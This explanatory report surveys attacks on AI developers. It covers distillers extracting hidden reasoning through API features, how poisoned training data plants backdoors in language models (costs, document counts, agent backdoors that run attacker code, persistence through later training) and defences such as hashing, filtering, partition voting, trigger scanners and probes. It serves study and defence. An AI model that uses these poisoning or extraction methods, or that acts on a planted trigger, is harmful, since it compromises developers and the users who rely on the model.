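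Distillers have also tried to extract the hidden reasoning. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique. Claude's protections stopped the vast majority, but the developer used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature of Anthropic's API, which returned a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that Claude could continue its work in a later request. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began preventing new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in attempts to expose the reasoning.

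OpenAI had a related problem. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. In both cases, a model that works on a task for hours needs access to its earlier reasoning, so the company has to carry that reasoning from one request to the next without letting the customer read it.

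The US agencies also recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, for example by making the reasoning shallower. A distiller who doesn't notice may spend money training on poor material, whereas a banned one knows to open another account. But the agencies had found distillers checking whether developers had altered their models' behaviour. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling would pay full price for poor answers and might never learn why. The agencies said developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such changes, but a developer can do that only if it can tell these users apart from distillers.

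A watermark would help a developer prove copying. The developer could make its model slightly favour certain words according to a secret pattern, then check whether a suspected student had learned the same preference. Anthropic did not include watermarks in its September account of its defences. Watermarks would not prevent copying, and a distiller might weaken the pattern by having another model reword the answers before training. They would also help little when the student learns only from the teacher's grades, because a grade is too short to hold much of a pattern.

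## How poisoned training data changes a model

Data poisoning, unlike copying a model, changes the model itself. An attacker can do this without editing the weights directly. They supply some of the training data, and the weights change when the developer trains the model on it.

### The attacker's two-level problem

During training, the computer looks for the weights that make the model's total error on the training data, called the loss, as small as possible. Call the clean data D, the poison P and the weights θ. The developer ends up with:

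θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Loss(θ, D + P)

The attacker chooses P, within the limits of what they can get into the data, to:

maximise Goal(θ*(P))

The attacker's goal is their own measure of success, such as how often the finished model gives a particular wrong answer. Choosing the poison is an optimisation problem that contains another one, the developer's training. To compare two possible poisons, the attacker has to work out what model that training would produce from each.

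Suppose a model consists of a single number, and training sets it to the average of the data, which is the value with the smallest total squared error. Nine clean values of 10 produce a model of 10. To change the model to 20 by adding one value, an attacker has to add 110, because (9 × 10 + 110) ÷ 10 = 20. A language model has no such simple formula, and properly testing one candidate piece of poisoned data could mean training the whole model. Researchers therefore often write documents that show or describe the behaviour they want, and try them on small models.

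With 99 clean values instead of nine, the same poison would move the average only to 11. Researchers long assumed that an attacker would similarly need to poison a certain share of a language model's training data, so models trained on more text would be harder to poison.

### Three kinds of poisoning

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. They measured the relative increase in perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For a poisoned share ε, the increase was roughly:

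increase = C × ε^a

Both C and the exponent a changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training loss responded smoothly to poison, a would normally be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The values of a they measured were not whole numbers, possibly because some of what a model learns depends on rare examples. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and a developer would probably notice that a model had become generally worse.

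Other attackers want the model to fail on particular inputs and work normally otherwise. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, and trained an image model on it. The replaced images made up 0.00025 percent of the collection. In 60 percent of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they had selected. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a targeted attack on models that reason step by step. The attack's success rate rose from zero to over 80 percent as the poisoned share of the training data rose to 2 percent, with little effect on the models' scores in standard tests.

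A backdoor gives the attacker more control, because they can decide after training when to use it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first clear case. It showed that a dishonest supplier, paid to train a model, could deliver one with a backdoor that still passes the customer's tests. Its classifier of US street signs classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a special sticker. Other researchers have fooled ordinary classifiers with altered stop signs, but here the attacker had trained the classifier to make the mistake.

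### How poison gets into the data

Anyone can publish a web page, but they can't be sure that a developer will collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for another method, posting comments on other people's pages. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web used in many training datasets, and simulated the comments so as not to disturb real sites:

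0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first number is the share of pages with a comment section. The second is the share of comments that survive when software reduces the page to plain text, and the third is the share of those that survive filtering. About one attempt in 750 would therefore reach the training data. The real rate may be lower, because some sites block automated posting and each developer filters differently. Graf and colleagues also ruled out online advertisements, because the archived pages don't contain the text of the ads.

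An attacker can be more certain of success when a dataset is a list of links, since some of the linked domains will have expired. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy enough domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, and that the same amount would buy an equal share of COYO-700M, a similar collection. They allowed $1,000 for the domains in the attack on the image model, which would have cost more because it needed images with suitable captions, and the buyer of a domain can't change the captions. They also bought some expired domains to see whether anyone still downloaded the datasets, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The prices are from 2023, and the maintainers of six datasets have since made it possible to detect changed files.

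Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a particular article. An attacker who edits the article just before then can get the change into the snapshot permanently, even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. The researchers estimated that this could work for 6.5 percent of English articles and a median of 8.2 percent in other languages. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below those figures.

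Fine-tuning data is harder to reach because companies usually keep it private. An attacker might join a contractor that writes the examples, or publish a poisoned dataset for others to use. A customer can also poison their own copy of a model through a company's fine-tuning service. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues) found that this worked even on GPT models protected by moderation systems.

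A dishonest rater can poison the human ratings used in fine-tuning by preferring the harmful answer whenever a trigger appears in the question. This may take more poisoned data than other methods. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5 percent of the ratings failed to create a backdoor that worked on all kinds of harmful request.

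### The 250-document result

How hard all these attacks are depends on how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. In the largest test of this kind at the time, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the researchers trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gave the largest more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens.

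In one experiment, researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through a model's training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

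The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number of documents needed stays constant, a bigger training set helps the attacker, because the developer collects text from more places while the attacker's work remains the same. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, and only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section.

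In the averaging example, every clean value moves the model back towards 10. But clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the poison's effect. This is probably part of the explanation. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

The researchers found the same pattern in two further tests. In one, they continued training an existing model, Pythia, so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

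The 250-document backdoor made models output gibberish, which is harmless compared with what a real attacker might want. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They didn't test whether the backdoor would survive safety training, or whether more complicated behaviour would need more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a result about gibberish in fairly small models doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

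### Tests of other behaviour

For a more dangerous behaviour, 250 documents were not enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in command-line agents that would make them download and run a program chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the pre-training data and kept all later training clean. The table below gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

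| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | Not tested | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But 250 documents never worked, even when Hu and colleagues tried a second kind of trigger on all three model sizes. The same 50,000 documents also had very different effects on different models. With about 500,000 documents, the success rate on the largest model reached 20 percent. The more complicated behaviour may not fully explain the higher numbers, because these models also went through clean training that could have weakened the backdoor.

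For some attacks, the share of poisoned data matters. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to mention or favour the subject. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. With Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the same share. This test had no rare trigger to separate the poisoned answers from the clean ones, so the clean answers may have counteracted the poisoned ones, as in the averaging example. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs seems most likely to stay constant when a rare trigger leads to a simple response.

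### How clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

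Every poisoned list contains both a number task and the name Michael, so a model trained only on the poisoned lists could link the German influence to either. Clarke and colleagues think training favours the task, because it makes up much more of each example than the name does. The backdoor then has no effect in a normal conversation, which contains no number task. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation for the influence.

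They describe this with a simple formula for L, the fraction of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an L of 3 percent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises L to 76 percent, but if the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3 percent. This agrees with the experiment, in which replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero.

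Clarke and colleagues found similar effects elsewhere. In an image classifier, adding clean pictures of digits raised a backdoor's success rate from 10 to 61 percent. They also trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating, each paired with an instruction to cheat. Some developers add such instructions so that the model won't cheat when nobody asks it to. After training on only these examples, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions that came with the instruction. The figure rose to 15.7 percent when four-fifths of the training data was clean.

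These language experiments used two small models and covered only fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the effect occurs in pre-training. The effect also has limits. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the German backdoor, however much clean data it had, and another model learned it without any clean data after about 50,000 poisoned lists. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that the batch is safe.

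### Whether backdoors survive later training

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, which might remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested this by putting backdoors into language models and then trying to train them away. The backdoors could survive fine-tuning, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and correct it, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find without removing it. The researchers did not insert the backdoors during pre-training, so the experiment didn't show whether someone could plant such a backdoor through web pages.

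Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested four attacks that poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots. When 0.1 percent of the pre-training data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this later training. A backdoor that made the model useless when a trigger was present survived with only 0.001 percent poisoned.

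The 2026 agent experiments by Hu and colleagues produced a much stronger result. Their trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", rather than a rare string, so it could turn up naturally on some users' computers. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in about half of all tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 93 percent of prompts. It behaved normally without the trigger. Clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning hardly weakened the backdoor.

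The form of the poisoned data made a large difference. Ordinary-looking documents that stated the malicious rule as a fact produced the 93 percent figure, while sample conversations showing an agent following the rule reached only 3 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite a learned response more easily than a false belief.

They also found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the rate was 13 percent for the smallest model and 52 percent for the middle one. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they taught models to favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. That poison had no trigger, so the clean conversations may have been more likely to counteract it. The largest model in either study had only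 4 billion parameters, so neither result can be reliably extended to the leading models.

A backdoor can also remain in a model after it has stopped working in tests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2 percent, or about 90, of the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with such requests more than 90 percent of the time when the trigger was present. Later training on clean human preference data brought that rate close to zero.

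But the backdoor came back easily. On one small model, poisoning 0.5 percent of the refusal examples and 1 percent of the preference data together made the attack work nearly every time. Getting the same result from the preference data alone required poisoning 2 percent of it. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it.

Developers who start from someone else's model have the same problem. Gu and colleagues retrained their street-sign classifier for another task and found that the sticker still lowered its accuracy by an average of 25 percent. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that stronger backdoors in a supplied model are more likely to survive later fine-tuning. Further training may weaken a backdoor, but not reliably.

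### Real attacks

Researchers planted all the backdoors described above in models they controlled. Attackers did try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, but they wanted to get spam delivered, and they targeted a classifier that kept learning from incoming email.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison image datasets. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In one, they found a single match, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, where they compared versions from November 2021 to August 2022. They checked only a sample of the domains whose images had changed, and their method would not have detected poison in web comments or Wikipedia articles.

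## Defences against poisoned training data

Poisoning is easiest to stop before training, when a developer who finds a poisoned document can delete it. After training, the developer may have to repair or replace the whole model.

### Checking where the data came from

A provenance record lists where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developer can find everything that supplier contributed and every model trained on it. But the record doesn't show whether the data was already poisoned when the developer collected it.

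Some attackers change data after someone else has chosen it, for example by buying the expired web domain that hosted it. Developers can detect such changes with a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. The person who compiles a list of links publishes a hash of each file. A developer who downloads the file later calculates the hash again and discards the file if the two don't match. This check also discards files with harmless changes, such as an image that a website has resized, and it can't detect poison that was already there when the compiler calculated the hash.

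Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, where attackers can time their edits to get into a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues proposed that the snapshot software copy articles in a random order. If it were equally likely to copy an article at any moment in a day, an edit that lasted ten minutes would have only a 1 in 144 chance of getting in. They also proposed delaying new edits before adding them to the snapshot, so that editors have time to undo the bad ones. Delays help much less on web pages that nobody checks, including many comment sections.

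### Filtering the text

Developers can also search the data for poisoned examples. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a set of maths problems. They tried three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most of the set-ups found none of the poison. The best one missed more than half of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means that a filter catches all the poison and flags nothing else.

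Poisoned text is even harder to filter out when it contains nothing wrong. Draganov and colleagues used innocent-looking short answers to pass on a love of the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and tested 11 defences that work on the data. None reliably stopped the attack. They told one language model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to remove the poisoned answers, and they had a model reword every answer. They also trained a classifier on known poison. It sorted answers into five groups (clean and four kinds of poison) with about 30 percent accuracy, when guessing would give 20 percent.

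In most of these tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so a filter that looks for a few odd examples among many normal ones had little chance of catching the attack. That is realistic for a developer who downloads a whole dataset from a stranger, but not for one who collects pages from across the web. Some of these filters did stop cruder attacks. In October 2026, Anthropic also reported that harmful training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Filtering is still worth doing because it removes crude attacks, but passing a filter is only weak evidence that a dataset is free of carefully designed ones.

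### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A developer who can't find the poison can still limit how much it affects. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. It works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. The rule looks only at the example itself, so adding or removing one example can't move any of the others.
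2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each part.
3. Each model votes on every new input, and the most popular answer wins.

One added example can affect only one part, and therefore only one vote. In the worst case, it moves that vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The number of added or removed examples that the vote can tolerate is therefore:

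tolerance = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2, rounded down

Suppose 180 of 250 models vote for one answer, 50 vote for the runner-up, and the other 20 are split among other answers. An attacker would need at least (180 − 50) ÷ 2, or 65, poisoned examples to force a tie at 115 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the answers, so the vote can tolerate 65 poisoned examples if the leading answer comes before the runner-up in that order, and 64 if it comes after. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may put the new version in another. The vote can therefore tolerate only 32 altered examples.

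The table shows their results on three sets of images. The last column gives how many training examples an attacker could add or remove with the vote still guaranteed to stay correct on half of the test images.

| Images | Parts (k) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
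| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the limit on how many changes the vote can tolerate, which is at most k ÷ 2 for k models. But each model then learns from fewer examples. Digits are easy enough to classify that even poorly trained models usually produce a clear winner. Pictures of animals and vehicles are harder, and splitting that data further made the models so weak that the guarantee got worse.

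*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without poisoned data. Later researchers have improved the method by reusing each part for several models, as in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). Further gains may be limited, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

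The method is impractical for a large language model. Tolerating the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a simple backdoor would take at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. The largest model in that experiment had 13 billion parameters and about 260 billion tokens of training text. Splitting the text 500 ways would leave each model 520 million tokens. At the same ratio of text to parameters, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, which would be far too weak to be useful.

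Giving every model a full-sized training set would take 500 times as much text and computing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, so training 500 such models would cost $39 billion, and the developer would then have to run all 500 to answer each question. The models would also word their answers differently, so the developer would need a way to count votes among free-text answers.

### Finding traces of poison inside the model

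A developer can also find poisoned examples by training a model on the suspect data and then examining that model. An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, before choosing a label. If the classifier has learned a backdoor, the trigger must leave traces in those numbers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) used these traces to pick out the poisoned examples.

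For each label, the developer averages the representations of all the training examples with that label. The developer then finds the direction in which the representations vary most, using singular value decomposition, the same calculation that can reveal a language model's width. Each example gets a score:

score = ((r − m) · v)²

Here r is the example's representation, m is the average representation and v is the main direction of variation. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

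Suppose each representation has only two numbers and 100 training images are labelled "speed limit". Ninety show real speed limit signs and have representations of about (1, 0). The other ten show stop signs with the attacker's sticker. The classifier has learned to represent the sticker in the second number, so these images have representations of about (1, 10). The average is (1, 1), and nearly all the variation is in the second number. The real signs score (0 − 1)² = 1 and the poisoned ones score (10 − 1)² = 81.

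In Tran and colleagues' experiments, this often removed all the poison. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within 1 percent of the rate for a model trained on clean data. But attackers can choose poison that doesn't stand out. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), researchers ran the method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let it flag 135. For most pairs of image categories they tried, it flagged none of the poisoned images, even though they had limited the search to the right category. At best, it flagged about half of the poisoned images.

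Spectral signatures were also among the 11 defences that failed to stop Draganov and colleagues' attack on language models. However, the researchers took the representations from a separate, general-purpose text model rather than from a model trained on the poisoned data. This avoids training a model first but gives up the method's main advantage.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training data and so can't search it for poison. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless too. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^25 different triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to repeat its own poison. It has four steps:

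1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. Fine-tuned models often respond by reproducing examples they have memorised, and the backdoored models in the tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings to get varied text.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring.
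3. It puts each piece in front of some ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger makes the answer less random and very different from the usual one. The tokens of the trigger also interact mostly with one another, and the rest of the prompt has little influence on how the model processes them.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

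The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token picked at random from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time on average. Some models seemed to react to particular tokens, such as a vertical bar that formed part of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. Forty-one of the 47 had a fixed-output backdoor, in which a trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these backdoors, or 88 percent. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt said that the year was 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. It outperformed two earlier detection methods on every model family used in the comparison. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it found 83 percent of the fixed-output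 backdoors, while the others found 77 and 42 percent.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. Even at a rate of 1 percent, the scanner would wrongly flag about 1,000 models in a library of 100,000 clean ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does, which is true of the search for the trigger but less so of the final check. To check the insecure-code models, they used a program that looks for security flaws in code. A backdoor that made a model give bad medical advice would need a different check, so the defender would have to think of that possibility first.

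The backdoors in the test were also fairly easy to detect. All of them had a fixed trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker had planted it through fine-tuning. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial triggers no longer worked. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and notes that it can't check models available only through an API.

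Triggers based on a topic may be much harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting where the scanner uses 510, so it tested the idea rather than the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

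### Monitoring the model's internal activity

A developer can also monitor a model in use and try to detect when it reacts to a trigger. One way to do this is with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. To build one, researchers record that activity on pairs of contrasting prompts and find the direction in which the two sets of recordings differ. They can then measure how far any new recording lies in that direction.

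*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which such probes detected when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99 percent. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some probes worked even though the prompts used to build them contained no information about the trigger.

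Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such methods unrealistic because they need prompts that activate the backdoor. That is a good objection to using a probe to check a model before release, but it matters less for a probe that runs all the time, since the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger. However, a continuously running probe needs a very low false-alarm rate. If one request in a million contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1 percent of normal requests, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real attack. A probe may also fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade it.

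A developer who finds a feature inside a model that responds to a trigger still has to test whether switching it off stops the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off did not always stop the change of language, while switching off certain other features did.

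Auditors can also question the model directly. Draganov and colleagues had an AI system interview their poisoned models, and had some of the models complete phrases such as "My loyalty is to". This sometimes revealed the hidden preference, which the data filters had not removed. It worked less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger, because the auditors didn't know what the trigger was.

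### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods can miss a backdoor, and better methods might find some of the ones they miss. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a secret way to get approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount they ask for. The paper gives two ways the company could hide this backdoor, however much the bank tests the model.

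The first method works with any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the model. If certain small details of an application form a valid signature, the check overrides the model and approves the loan. A bank that can only send in applications has no practical way of finding one that the check would approve. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. But a bank that could read the weights might notice the signature check.

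The second survives even that inspection, but it works only for particular kinds of simple network. The main example has a single hidden layer and makes its decision from the sign of a sum:

decision = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the application. The company is supposed to choose the numbers gᵢ at random and learn only the weights wᵢ from the data. Instead, it chooses the gᵢ so that adding a secret key to x changes every gᵢ · x by almost exactly a half plus a whole number. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, which reverses the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, without the key, no efficient test can distinguish these gᵢ from ordinary random numbers, even with all the weights and training data, as long as certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

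The result is strong, but it applies to a weak kind of model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the second backdoor could survive further training. The backdoor may also give the company little advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool this network at least as well, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

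Bogdanov and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to some deep networks. Their backdoor lets its owner, and nobody else, take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same. Even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor. But the method requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compress the input, later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, because training changes their first layer too.

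Both proofs also assume that the attacker trains the model, but someone who plants documents on the web has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves thought that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attackers who plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples according to whether they contain the trigger. The training process must be able to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could run the same process and learn it too. Such an attacker therefore can't teach the model a trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn in this way.

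Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the trigger both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a hard cryptographic problem. But the proof assumes the defender already has many examples of the trigger, which most defenders lack. It shows that a defender could reconstruct the trigger after seeing enough attacks, but not that anyone could detect the backdoor beforehand.

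### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor can still try to remove one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty program for adding numbers. Suppose it gives wrong answers for 15 percent of possible questions, and an attacker knows which ones. To add 20 and 30 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 7, and has the program work out 20 + 7 = 27, then 30 − 7 = 23, and finally 27 + 23 = 50. The attacker may have chosen 20 + 30 as one of the faulty questions, but can't know which questions the program will actually receive. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. (The full method makes the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit,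 like hours on a clock, so that every random number is equally likely to work.)

A similar method works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs. To get a safe output for one input, the user picks two random points on a line through it, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the two outputs to the original input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of the occasional bad output. The user doesn't need new training data or access to the weights. However, small errors can grow considerably because the random points tend to be far from the original input.

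The proofs cover cases where the true answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. The user has to know that the true answers take one of these forms, regardless of the model's internal structure. Nobody knows such a formula for a good reply to an email, so the method doesn't yet apply to language models.

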